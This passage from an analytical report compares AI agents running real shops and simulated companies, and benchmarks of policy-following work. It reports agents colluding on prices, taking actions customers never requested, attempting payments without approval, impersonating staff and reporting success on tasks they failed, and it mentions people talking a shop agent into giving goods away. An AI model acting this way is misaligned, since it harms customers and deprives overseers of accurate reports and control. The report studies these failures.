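| Physical | Restocked shelves and delivered goods | Looked after the shop | Made coffee and served customers |
| Legal and financial | Approved purchases and issued refunds | Signed the lease, helped with permits, employed and paid the staff | Signed the lease, handled registration and tax steps that needed BankID |
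| Correcting the agent | Reviewed emails, reminded agents to make a profit, stopped the onion contract | Prompted, reviewed and carried out the dismissal | Pointed out unusable orders, told Mona to stop impersonating staff |

Luna chose the stock and hired the staff at Andon Market from one general instruction, so The Next Web overstates the human role when it claims that every important decision there followed a human prompt. But in all three businesses, people dealt with many of the situations that could have become expensive or illegal, which are the ones a company would most want to know an agent could handle alone.

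Andon provided some of this protection deliberately. It formally employs Luna's workers and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Other protection came from what staff happened to know, such as an employee's knowledge of onion contracts and the baristas' knowledge of what happens to an egg in a high-speed oven. A company that replaced its experienced staff would lose both kinds of protection.

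### One shop, one café and no comparison

Andon Market's losses are weak evidence that Luna is a bad manager, because no human ran a similar shop for comparison. Rent is more than half of the shop's estimated costs, and Andon took on the lease. A capable human selling candles and books from the same address might also have lost money, and the founders say they never expected the shop to make much. A better experiment would give human managers and agents the same budget to run several similar shops. This would be expensive, but it would separate the effects of bad management from those of a bad location.

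Comparing the shop with the café is not very useful because they differ in trade, country, budget and AI model. Newer models may also do better. Backlund hopes to keep Luna running for the full lease and to try new models as they come out, which would allow a comparison of models within one shop. Sales would still change with the seasons and the neighbourhood as well as with the model.

Customers' curiosity about the AI also distorts the results. Andon Market's home page advertises the shop as San Francisco's first "AI-owned boutique" and lists its press coverage. *On Running a Real Business*, posted in Luna's name thirteen days after the shop opened, conceded that some customers came because of the AI and that their curiosity wouldn't sustain a three-year lease. The novelty of the vending machines probably reduced their profits overall, because it attracted people who wanted to trick the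 agent. Andon reports several such attempts on most days at every one of its office sites, and accepts that this may make the tests less realistic.

Andon has an interest in the outcome too. Its main business is testing models for AI developers before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. On its recruitment page, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, the company promises organisations "without humans in the loop" and calls the machine at Anthropic "a huge hit". Barmann says Andon Market has no clear purpose beyond marketing. But Andon sells safety tests, so it can benefit from its agents' failures as well as their successes, and it has less reason than Salesforce to hide the failures.

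The bigger problem is that unusual mistakes, such as an order for 120 eggs, make better stories than routine successes, such as a month of correct milk orders. Andon's accounts are good evidence that agents can set up a small business and can make these particular mistakes, but we can't tell from them how many ordinary decisions the agents got right.

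## Simulated companies run by agents over many months

Researchers can restart a simulated company as often as they like, give every AI model the same market, and count how many go bankrupt. Andon can't repeat the same month at its real San Francisco shop with a different manager. Andon's Vending-Bench began this line of work in 2025. Newer simulations give agents much larger businesses, in which decisions affect one another and results can take weeks to appear.

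### How CEO-Bench works

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent's score is the company's cash after 500 simulated days, and the run ends early if cash falls below zero.

The agent has 34 tools. It can set prices, buy advertising, fund product development and customer support, rent computing capacity, pay for market research, post on simulated social media and negotiate with large customers. It also has a database of subscriptions, payments and support tickets, which it analyses by writing its own programs. It can take any number of actions before moving on to the next simulated week.

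Customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for research. Each customer has a maximum price and, at any given price, a minimum acceptable quality. The agent can't see either, so it has to infer them from who subscribes, who cancels and who complains. What it learns soon goes out of date, because competitors improve their products, customers grow more demanding and the economy expands and contracts.

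### One price rise

Suppose NovaMind has 1,000 subscribers paying $25 a month, and the agent raises the price to $30. The numbers are invented, but the simulator's formulas determine the direction of each effect described here.

A higher price raises the quality that customers require. Say the product's quality is 60 points, and one customer required 55 at the old price but requires 62 at the new one. She doesn't leave immediately, because customers reconsider only when their monthly bill is due. She then switches to another NovaMind plan if she finds one acceptable, and otherwise cancels.

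If 100 customers cancel in the first month, the other 900 pay $27,000, which is $2,000 more than before. But cancellations damage the company's reputation, so fewer new customers sign up. The remaining customers are also less satisfied, so they raise more support tickets and may now leave over a competitor's improvement that wouldn't have tempted them at $25. Suppose these effects together reduce NovaMind's customer count by 40 a month.

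| Month | Paying customers | Revenue | Running total compared with keeping the old price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | $27,000 | +$2,000 |
| 2 | 860 | $25,800 | +$2,800 |
| 3 | 820 | $24,600 | +$2,400 |
| 4 | 780 | $23,400 | +$800 |
| 5 | 740 | $22,200 | −$2,000 |

Serving fewer customers also costs less, which would delay the loss a little. An agent that checked after two months would conclude the price rise had worked, and might well raise prices again. By the fifth month it would see the damage but couldn't be sure of the cause, since a competitor's new product could have led to the same cancellations.

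### Three models that made money

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished above $1 million in their best run, and none beat a simple program the researchers wrote for comparison.

| Who ran the company | Cash after the best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program | $15.76 million | |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
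| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |

Qwen 3.7 Max was one of nine models that completed at least one run but never ended with as much money as they started with. The other four went bankrupt in every run.

Ranking models by their best run overstates how well unreliable models perform. An agent that succeeds in one run out of three has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs. But a company that hands over a department gets only one attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs ended in bankruptcy around day 190.

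Two of the three successful models also ended their best runs with no customers. Claude Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base and lost all of it partway through, and GPT-5.6 Sol gradually ran its customer base down to zero by day 420. Only Claude Fable 5 still had customers in the final week. The score counts only cash on the last day, so an agent can do well by collecting what cash it can and letting the company fail. An owner who wanted to keep running the business after day 500 would rank these runs quite differently.

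In its best run, Claude Fable 5 invested for the long term. Its cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 while it paid for development, advertising and computing capacity, and the profits came later. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested finished below its starting cash. They took this as a sign that models are also weak at short-term goals, but the early drop in cash in Fable 5's best run suggests that 50 days may be too short for a new company to earn back what it spends on growth.

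The software around a model also mattered a great deal. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when the researchers ran them inside their developers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, where they took far fewer actions per simulated day. The researchers suspect the tools' instructions focus too much on programming. A company therefore can't assume a model will match its published score in whatever product the company buys.

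### Losing to a simple program

The program that beat every agent uses no AI. It offers three plans at $12, $25 and $55 a month and never changes the prices. It focuses on one group of customers, spending $6,000 a day on improving the product for them and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to them. It increases support spending as it gains subscribers, adjusts computing capacity by at most one step a week, and stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. It does no market research, ignores social media and never negotiates.

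The program had two unfair advantages. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the same simulated market and kept the best, whereas each model had three attempts. The program also used a table that the agents couldn't see, so it always advertised through the most effective channel for its customers. A fairer test would choose the best version on one set of simulated markets and compare it with the agents on a different set.

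The result still matters because it makes Claude Fable 5's growth from $1 million to $12.63 million weaker evidence of good management. A program earned 25% more by choosing a good group of customers, investing steadily and leaving its prices alone. Claude Fable 5's forecasts and changes of plan added less than a good fixed plan would have.

Companies considering agents should likewise compare them with ordinary code. A shop could use a few lines of code to automatically approve refund requests made within 30 days for orders under $50. This would be cheap, predictable and easy to check. If it settles 60% of the shop's refund requests, the shop should judge an agent mainly on the other 40%.

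The simple program is also a better yardstick than the paper's $2.2 billion estimate of the most anyone could earn. That estimate assumes the company starts ten research projects on day one, at a total cost of $9.2 million, when it has only $1 million.

### A year of online selling

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ¥100,000 and a simulated year on a Chinese online marketplace. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, and they based the simulation's 6,886 products and 576 suppliers on data from a real shopping platform. An agent can run up to four shops at once. It chooses what to sell, bargains with suppliers, sets prices, ships orders and deals with returns. The suppliers include 152 frauds that overcharge, deliver too little or send defective goods.

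The agent must also manage its cash. It pays suppliers immediately, but the platform holds the money from each sale for nine days after the goods ship. The money then goes into an online wallet, and the agent has to transfer it to the bank before using it to pay bills. The company goes bankrupt if its bank account is overdrawn for ten days in a row.

The researchers ran 18 models five times each.

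| Model | Average final assets | Share of purchase spending that went to frauds | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,425 | 18.5% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about ¥805,000 | 3.5% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | about ¥702,000 | 16.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about ¥259,000 | 0.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | about ¥1,100 | 20.1% | 4 of 5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most by a wide margin but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. It could still earn that much because fraud in this simulation does limited damage. Fraudulent suppliers' inflated prices are still within the range that an honest supplier might charge, and a short delivery contains at least 60% of the goods. In a real shop, defective goods might injure someone. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both avoiding fraud and bargaining, yet it earned less than a fifth as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. A benchmark that reported only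 final assets would not have shown that Claude Opus 4.7 was better at these two skills.

Averages can also hide bankruptcies. GPT-5.5 came third, although two of its five runs failed on day 17, before it had received any money from sales. If those two runs ended with almost nothing, the other three averaged about ¥1.2 million, so the overall average of ¥702,000 doesn't describe any of the five runs well.

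Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, all of them under GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5-Plus, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents started the day overdrawn 177 times, and in 66 of those cases they could have covered the shortfall just by transferring money from the online wallet.

The researchers work for the company that makes the Qwen models, and its Qwen3.8-Max-Preview came first among models that anyone can download. That is a reason for some caution, but they have published their code, so others can check the result.

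### Bargaining and repeated mistakes

An agent that buys the same product from the same supplier all year can learn the lowest price the supplier will accept. Fan and colleagues tested whether agents used this knowledge in 8,647 repeat purchases from honest suppliers. For each purchase, they measured how much more the agent paid than the lowest price it had already got. By this measure, an agent that pays ¥120, then ¥110, then ¥105 never overpays, while one that pays the same prices in reverse order overpays by ¥5 and then by ¥15.

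The researchers then compared each agent's overpayment with what it would have been if the same prices had come in a random order. Sixteen of the 18 models did no better than random, and most did clearly worse. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview clearly improved. Nearly all the models also made a larger share of their deals with frauds late in the year than early.

Poor memory is an obvious possible explanation, but Fan and colleagues point out that their experiment can't separate the effect of lost records from that of poor note-taking or a model's inability to learn while it works. The software deletes the oldest part of an agent's record when it gets too long, which is probably why Luna and Mona failed in their real businesses. Agents in the simulation could keep up to 20 permanent notes, but only about 2% of their actions involved working on them.

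The error analysis covers ten recurring mistakes. Every model made at least five of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made all ten. The most dangerous was buying stock that didn't sell. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus filled four shops in January, never cleared the stock, and went bankrupt in May.

Other mistakes cost less but were frequent. Agents made 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, and 943 of these were for a product that the agent bought from the same fraudulent supplier at least twice. Agents received no message identifying which supplier had sent a bad batch, but they had a tool for tracing returned goods. They also repeated about a third of their market and supplier searches, and some accepted a supplier's opening price without bargaining.

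Models that made fewer kinds of mistake didn't end up with more money, so counting mistakes is a poor way to judge an agent. Some apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. The program that won CEO-Bench never changed its prices, so the half of the models that changed theirs fewer than three times a year on average weren't necessarily careless, even in a market with seasons and sales.

### Suppliers that believe promises

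Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the current version of Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and has to cope with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. AI models play the suppliers. The agent's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700, according to Chen and colleagues.

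Andon has also tested agents that run competing vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging $11,182 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. This can't be compared with the $5,700, because here the agents faced competitors and could email one another. They used email to coordinate prices, though GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut a minimum price it had proposed itself. Rivals who agree on minimum prices usually break competition law, so a score that counts only money can reward behaviour that would get an agent's owner sued.

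Chen and colleagues, like Fan and colleagues, object to letting an AI model play the supplier, because an agent can talk it into unrealistic deals. Suppose an agent asks for a discount on 50 drinks and promises to order 10,000 next month. A real supplier would probably want a deposit, or at least remember the broken promise. A supplier played by an AI might cut its price from $2 to 50 cents, and the agent would profit from a promise it never had to keep. The benchmark would then measure how well agents can bluff another AI. The supplier's answers also vary from run to run, so a model can score higher just because it got a more generous supplier.

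E-Commerce Bench avoids this by splitting each supplier into two parts. An ordinary program sets the price and decides whether to accept an offer, and an AI model only turns the decision into a message. If the AI gets the price wrong, the system blocks the deal.

Like real people, though, AI-played suppliers can be persuaded. Unlike rule-based suppliers, they can also respond to an offer that no programmer foresaw, such as a buyer offering to take old stock in return for a discount. Still, rules are better for ranking agents, because every agent then faces the same supplier.

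### Rules that an agent wrote and ignored

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain et al., 2026) has agents run a start-up for a simulated year with $200,000, eight employees and six clients. About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The agent can see only its last 20 turns but can keep notes that stay in view all year.

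Of 36 runs by 12 models, 14 ended in bankruptcy. Five models made a profit on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each averaged more than $1 million. Keeping notes was the strongest predictor of success. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and listed the clients to avoid, though it once accepted a job from a client on that list.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept notes too, but didn't follow them. In one run it wrote a rule to take one job at a time, then accepted four jobs on the next turn. Over the whole run it averaged about seven jobs at once, and many failed because too few people were working on them. Unlike Luna's forgotten attendance policy, Sonnet's rule was in front of it on every turn, so a better memory wouldn't have helped.

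He and colleagues see this as a gap between reasoning and acting. However, their instructions told every agent to "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible". Sonnet may have been following those instructions instead of its notes. A company could easily cause the same conflict with standing instructions, for example by telling an agent to close tickets quickly when the agent has learned that some need more time.

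### A company made up of agents

In MiniCorp, a simulated online retailer built by Zeng and colleagues, several agents hold permanent jobs. Each may propose certain kinds of decisions, which an agent acting as chief executive approves or rejects. This setup is closer to a real department than a single agent doing everything would be. MiniCorp is mainly a tool for studying such companies and producing data to train agents, so its results focus less on which model earns the most.

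The chief executive rejected 29% of proposals about restocking and logistics and 25% of those about advertising and pricing, but only 13% of those about quality problems, so it was strictest about spending decisions. Seymour Cash, the chief executive in Project Vend, rejected only about 11% of requests for lenient treatment. Researchers could test whether the extra strictness helped by replaying some weeks with the rejected proposals approved.

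Zeng and colleagues also argue that the agents' work resembled that of a real office, because only 11% of 30,248 work items came from an agent's own plan for the week. Another 31% came from coworkers' messages, and the remaining 58% was unfinished work from the week before. This mix might be realistic, but so much unfinished work might also mean the office was falling behind.

The researchers checked more carefully than most that their market behaves like a real one. In one test, they cut prices by 20% for four weeks. Sales rose by 71% during the discount and were still 31% above normal over the next four weeks, because products that have sold well appear higher in search results. Nearly half of the extra sales came after the discount ended. In another test, a product went out of stock for two weeks, and 59% of the lost sales were lost after it was back in stock.

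These results follow patterns that other researchers have found in real markets. They also show that a company could badly misjudge an agent by looking at one month's sales. If an agent let a popular product run out in March, most of the damage might come in April and May. Zeng and colleagues haven't yet checked whether the simulator behaves the same way when they recreate the market from scratch.

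### How the designs compare

| | Vending-Bench 2 | YC-Bench | CEO-Bench | E-Commerce Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the agent deals with | Suppliers played by AI | Clients that follow rules | Customers and competitors that follow rules | Customers and suppliers that follow rules, with AI wording the suppliers' messages |
| Data | Real product names, with prices and demand generated by AI | Invented | Invented | Partly real, partly modelled on a real platform's records |
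| Runs per model | 5, averaged | 3, averaged | 3, ranked by the best | 5, averaged |
| Score | Money | Money | Money | Money and six other measures |

E-Commerce Bench has the strongest design of the four. Its rules are the same for every agent, its data are partly real, and its extra measures showed that the top earner was among the worst at avoiding fraud. But five runs are few when results vary so widely. Qwen3.7-Max finished one year with about ¥6,000 and another with about ¥359,000.

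CEO-Bench and E-Commerce Bench each test every model in the same simulated market, so more runs would show how consistent an agent is in that market but not how it would do in a different one. YC-Bench varies its market across three runs, which helps a little.

The scores also go out of date quickly. In CEO-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7's best run ended with about $71,000, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, reached $2.4 million. Chen and colleagues didn't test Claude Opus 5, the winner of Andon's vending contest, and a newer model may well have overtaken the simple program by now. The findings about how agents fail are more lasting, although newer models may not have some of those faults.

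### What success would say about a real department

An agent that did well in every run of several such simulations would show that it can pursue a goal through hundreds of connected decisions, spend money before seeing a return and adjust when the market changes. Unlike tests of single tasks, this would be evidence for the hardest claim a company might make, that the function keeps working when conditions change.

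It would be much weaker evidence that the agent could run a particular department. NovaMind's product is just a quality score, and its customer support is a budget that resolves tickets at a certain rate. The agent sets that budget but never reads a complaint about a leaking kettle or decides whether a hospital stay excuses a late return. Chen and colleagues also left out legal compliance, security and fundraising. MiniCorp's agents can choose only from a fixed list of actions, while a real department regularly gets requests nobody anticipated.

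Failure is somewhat easier to interpret. An agent that leaves its shop overdrawn when its wallet holds enough money to cover the debt probably shouldn't control a real company's bank account. But 25 bankruptcies in 48 runs don't show that people would do better, because neither CEO-Bench nor YC-Bench includes scores for human managers, some of whom would surely have gone bankrupt too.

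## Benchmarks of work under company rules

Tests in simulated companies mainly measure how much money an agent makes over many months. A real department also has rules to follow, and an agent can break one without it showing in the final accounts. Researchers can check for this with benchmarks that give an agent a request along with a company's policies, records and software. A program compares what the agent did with what the policies allow.

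### A $60 account that must keep $20

Suppose a customer's account holds $60 and must never drop below $20. The customer wants to pay an accountant $60 now and another $40 within two minutes. The agent pays the $60 immediately, which empties the account. A minute later, an $18.66 refund arrives and the agent posts a $50 adjustment, raising the balance to $68.66. The agent then pays the $40, leaving $28.66.

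The accountant has the right amount and the account ends above its minimum, so a check of the final balances would find nothing wrong. But the account was empty for a minute, and the later refund doesn't undo that. If the $20 was there to cover a guarantee, the guarantee was uncovered for that minute.

The example comes from *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which scores each attempt with the rule

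Success = G ∧ P ∧ F

G means that the agent reached the goal, P that it followed the rules about how to do the work, and F that it left protected items untouched and caused no forbidden side effects. The symbol ∧ means "and", so an attempt succeeds only if it passes all three, which is called strict success. In the example, G and F hold but P doesn't.

A program applies the rule by checking the records, including who approved what and when, after every relevant change. It doesn't compare the agent's actions with a reference answer, so the agent can take any route that breaks no rules.

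The scoring rule also fails an agent for trying to break a company rule, even if the software stops it. In one attempt, an agent tried to make a payment before the customer had approved it. The software refused, the customer then approved, and the agent finished the job without moving any money improperly. The agent would have paid without approval if nothing had stopped it, which matters to any company whose payment system has no such block, though a company whose controls worked might think it harsh to fail the attempt.

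### Fifty tasks at a payments company

Most of the researchers work for Ant International, a payments company. They based the benchmark's 50 tasks on a payments company's real procedures and disguised the confidential details. The agent has 789 documents to consult and 601 business tools, which it must find by searching. Another AI model plays the customer, answering questions and approving payments.

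Some of the documents are out of date, and others apply to a different product or country. The agent can't always use the newest one, because an expired insurance policy, for example, may still cover an accident that happened while it was in force.

Many tasks are hard because one decision uses up something that another decision needs. In one task, the agent has to pay two suppliers exactly $300 and $400 while keeping bank charges to $75. It can guarantee only one payment against deductions by other banks. If it guarantees the smaller one, both suppliers can still receive the right amount, but the charges reach $80.

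Zhao and colleagues tested ten models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Goal reached | Strict success | Attempts that broke a rule | Tasks solved in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 64.0% | 4.0% | Only one attempt per task |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 61.3% | 5.3% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 43.3% | 9.3% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 48.0% | 43.3% | 29.3% | 22.0% |
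| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 32.7% | 28.0% | 10.0% |

The gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol is one or two tasks out of 50, too small to show which model is better.

Checking whether models followed the rules made little difference to the best models' scores. Claude Opus 5 broke a rule in two attempts but missed the goal in both, so a check of the goal alone would have given it the same 64.0%. GPT-6 Sol reached the goal but broke a rule in five of its 150 attempts, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 14. In eight of those 14, the software blocked a payment or other request because the customer hadn't approved it. The best agents' main weakness on this benchmark is therefore that they often fail to finish the job. Rule-breaking that a goal check would miss is a bigger concern with weaker models, which a company might choose to save money.

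Strict success also counts an unfinished task and a broken rule as equal failures. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash have the same strict success rate, but GLM broke a rule in about three times as many attempts. Most companies would prefer DeepSeek, because a person can finish an incomplete task more easily than recover an improper payment.

A further test suggests why agents fail. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's strict success rate rose from 43.3% to 50.0% when the researchers gave it the right documents, and to 70.0% when they instead had the customer state all the relevant facts at the start. This agent seems to have more trouble asking the customer the right questions and remembering the answers than finding the right policy. A company could get some of the larger gain cheaply by having customers fill in a better form.

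Strict success rates vary a lot between benchmarks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) also checks outcomes, steps and policy, and the 16 systems it tested achieved strict success on 64.32% to 83.60% of its 555 tasks. A seller therefore can't quote a general strict success rate for an agent, only its rate on particular tasks.

### Succeeding three times running

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, a measure of how consistently an agent succeeds. It is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate.

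Researchers can estimate pass^k from a few attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four attempts at a task. Those four attempts form six pairs, and both attempts succeeded in three of those pairs, so the estimated pass^2 for that task is 50%.

GPT-6 Sol's pass^3 of 40.0% in the table means it solved 20 of the 50 tasks in all three attempts. If every task had the same 61.3% chance of success and the attempts were independent, it would solve about 0.613 × 0.613 × 0.613 = 23% of the tasks all three times, or 11 to 12 tasks. The chance of solving 20 or more would be less than 1 in 100. If GPT-6 Sol instead always solved some tasks and never solved the others, its pass^3 would equal its pass^1 of 61.3%.

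The observed 40% lies between these two extremes, so failures are only partly concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 92 of its 150 attempts. The 20 reliable tasks account for 60 of those successes, leaving 32 across the other 30 tasks. The agent completed none of those 30 more than twice, so it must have completed at least 16 of them once or twice. On at least 16 of the 50 tasks, about a third of the benchmark, the same agent with the same rules therefore succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

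### Choosing which cases to give an agent

Clustered failures help a company that can tell which tasks the agent is likely to fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent had an 88% chance of success on each of 30 tasks and a 21% chance on each of the other 20. Its average success rate would be 61% and its pass^3 would be 41%, close to GPT-6 Sol's results. If the company gave the agent only the first 30 tasks, the agent's success rate would rise from 61% to 88%.

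But the company would have to recognise each kind of case when it arrives, from signs such as the number of linked payments or a deadline that falls before the agent can get the information it needs. It can't just pick the cases that went well in a trial. An agent with an even chance of completing a task will succeed on all three attempts one time in eight, so GPT-6 Sol may have passed some of its 20 reliable tasks by luck. The company should choose its rule for sorting cases using one set of cases and check it on another.

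Cases that an agent always fails are fairly easy to manage, because even a short trial exposes them and the company can send them to staff. Cases that it usually gets right are more dangerous, because an agent that succeeds at a task 88% of the time will probably pass a single test and then fail about one customer in eight.

For these, a company could run the agent several times on a copy of its records and send the case to a person whenever the results differ. That would multiply the cost, and it wouldn't catch a mistake the agent makes every time.

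### Customer service from τ-bench to banking

BizAgentBench builds on a series of customer service benchmarks from Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents. In the original τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and the agent has a set of tools and a written policy. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. In 2024, leading agents such as those using OpenAI's GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks, and Yao and colleagues reported a pass^8 below 25% on the retail tasks.

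*MUA-RL* (2025) counts 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, each written to have only one correct outcome. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies, so an agent would have to give some wrong answers to get full marks.

Princeton also tests agents on the other 26 tasks. Its *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an agent that got 80.8% right and scored 0.65 for getting the same result each time. Another agent was slightly more consistent, at 0.69, but got only 32.1% right. A company should therefore ask for both consistency and accuracy, which pass^k combines in one figure.

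The next version, τ²-bench, added phone support tasks in which the customer also has to act. For example, the agent might need to talk the customer through changing a setting that it can't change itself. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects published scores, lists 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. If that score is right, these tasks are now too easy to show differences between the best agents.

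*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a third version, is much harder. It adds an invented bank with about 700 linked documents. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a task requires information from 18.6 documents on average. At launch in March 2026, the best model solved 25.5% of the tasks. Giving agents the right documents raised the best score only to about 40%, so here too, finding the policy was only part of the problem.

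Scores have since doubled. Sierra later reported 37.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and by the start of December Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%. Sierra and Artificial Analysis ran their tests separately, so some of the increase could come from differences in method.

Failures fall on the same tasks much more often here than on BizAgentBench. GPT-5.5 solved 20.6% of the banking tasks in all four attempts, ten times the 2% expected if every task had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent. A bank that could identify those tasks beforehand would have a fairly reliable agent for about a fifth of the banking tasks, even though the agent fails most attempts overall.

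Sierra also found that many models did what the customer asked and then took further actions without permission. For example, an agent might order a replacement card and also file a fraud dispute that nobody had requested. The dispute opens an investigation at the bank, even though filing it might seem like good service in the conversation.

Customers in these tests mostly make legitimate requests, so a company would learn little from τ-bench scores alone about whether an agent can be talked into breaking the rules. In *FraudBench* (2026), callers try to get a banking agent to do something unsafe, and the right response may be to refuse or to pass the case to a person. Wall Street Journal reporters showed how much this matters when they talked Anthropic's shop agent into giving away a games console.

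### Work across other departments

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on work beyond customer service. In a small simulated software company, agents browse internal websites, write code, run programs and message coworkers. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks on its own.

The only more recent ranking is AnotherWrapper's *The Agent Company* (2026), from a site that compares models' prices and scores. It listed only nine models in October 2026, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp led with 52.4%. That model is old by now, and the list probably reflects which developers published a score more than what current agents can do.

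*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) has more current results. Its tasks cover six departments and are based on common patterns of work from Zapier, a company that connects business software. In one task, the agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and tell the right team. The customer records contain three companies called Meridian, the spreadsheet has an old exchange rate above the current one, and the rule about whom to tell is in an email that the agent has to find.

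A program grades the agent's work using only the final records. In the Meridian task, it checks for three things that should have happened and three that shouldn't have, such as an email to the wrong sales team. Without the second kind of check, an agent could pass by emailing everyone. The program can detect only mistakes that remain in the final records, so it would miss the $60 account, whose balance had recovered by the end.

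In April 2026, the best models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks in Zapier's AutomationBench. By late November, the top score had risen to 56.32%, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. The best model's score varied widely by department.

| Department | Tasks the best model got completely right |
|---|---|
| Marketing | 68% |
| Operations | 68% |
| Finance | 65% |
| Sales | 59% |
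| Support | 46% |
| Human resources | 43% |

Support ranks near the bottom, although companies report some of their greatest successes with agents there. These results don't necessarily conflict, because resolution rates include many simple questions, whereas the benchmark tasks involve updating several systems correctly.

In *AutomationBench-AA*, Artificial Analysis runs the same benchmark but gives credit for parts of a task. It divides the checks into objectives, which the agent has to achieve, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. Google's Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of the objectives, but its score falls to 79.3% once broken guardrails count against it. Vendors would probably advertise the higher figure, but most business users would want to know both.

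Small error rates also add up over a long task. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) counts nearly 12,000 checks over 657 tasks, or about 18 per task. If an agent passed each check 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get only 58% of tasks completely right.

An agent can avoid breaking rules by doing very little, which is presumably why Google's small Gemma 3 models were among those with the fewest broken guardrails, averaging 0.00 per task. A safety score therefore needs a score for finished work beside it, which is why Zhao and colleagues' rule requires both.

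Agents also often report success when they have failed. Zapier describes an analysis in which Anthropic's Opus reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini in 91%. A company that relies on an agent to escalate difficult cases needs it to detect its own failures, and none of the three did so reliably. Newer models may do better.

### Parts of a function that none of them tests

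All of these benchmarks are scored on the assumption that the policy is correct. BizAgentBench tests whether an agent knows which rule is in force, but not whether it can tell that the rule is bad. Suppose a shop's agent noticed that the 30-day return limit was driving away good customers. It would earn no marks for proposing 45 days, and would lose marks if it applied the new limit.

The benchmarks also don't test whether an agent can notice a new kind of problem. BizAgentBench and AutomationBench start each task with a fresh copy of the records, so nothing carries over from one task to the next. If ten customers complained about a leaking kettle, each complaint would appear in a separate task, and an agent could handle all ten refunds perfectly without any chance to find the fault behind them.

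Exceptions are also difficult to include, because the more room a task leaves for judgement, the harder it is for a program to mark. Whoever writes the answer key can specify whether a customer who was in hospital gets her refund, but they have then already made the decision that a real support desk would have to make.

Researchers could test some of this by giving an agent 500 support cases in order, hiding a product fault in ten of them, and asking only for the cases to be settled. The agent would pass if it reported the fault without being asked and raised no false alarms. To test policy changes, they could let it propose a new returns rule, then measure the effect on simulated customers whose behaviour it hadn't seen. They should also give human support staff the same cases, because BizAgentBench, like CEO-Bench and YC-Bench, has no human scores for comparison.

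## What went wrong in live use and how long it took to notice

An agent's mistake in a live department can keep doing harm until somebody finds it, whereas in a benchmark a program records each broken rule and nobody is harmed. Time to discovery is the time from an agent's mistake until someone who can correct it learns of it. The longer it is, the more customers a repeated mistake affects.

Seven incidents have enough first-hand evidence to compare. Five happened at companies using chatbots or agents for ordinary work. In the other two, agents that OpenAI was testing got into other organisations' systems.

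### Two invented rules

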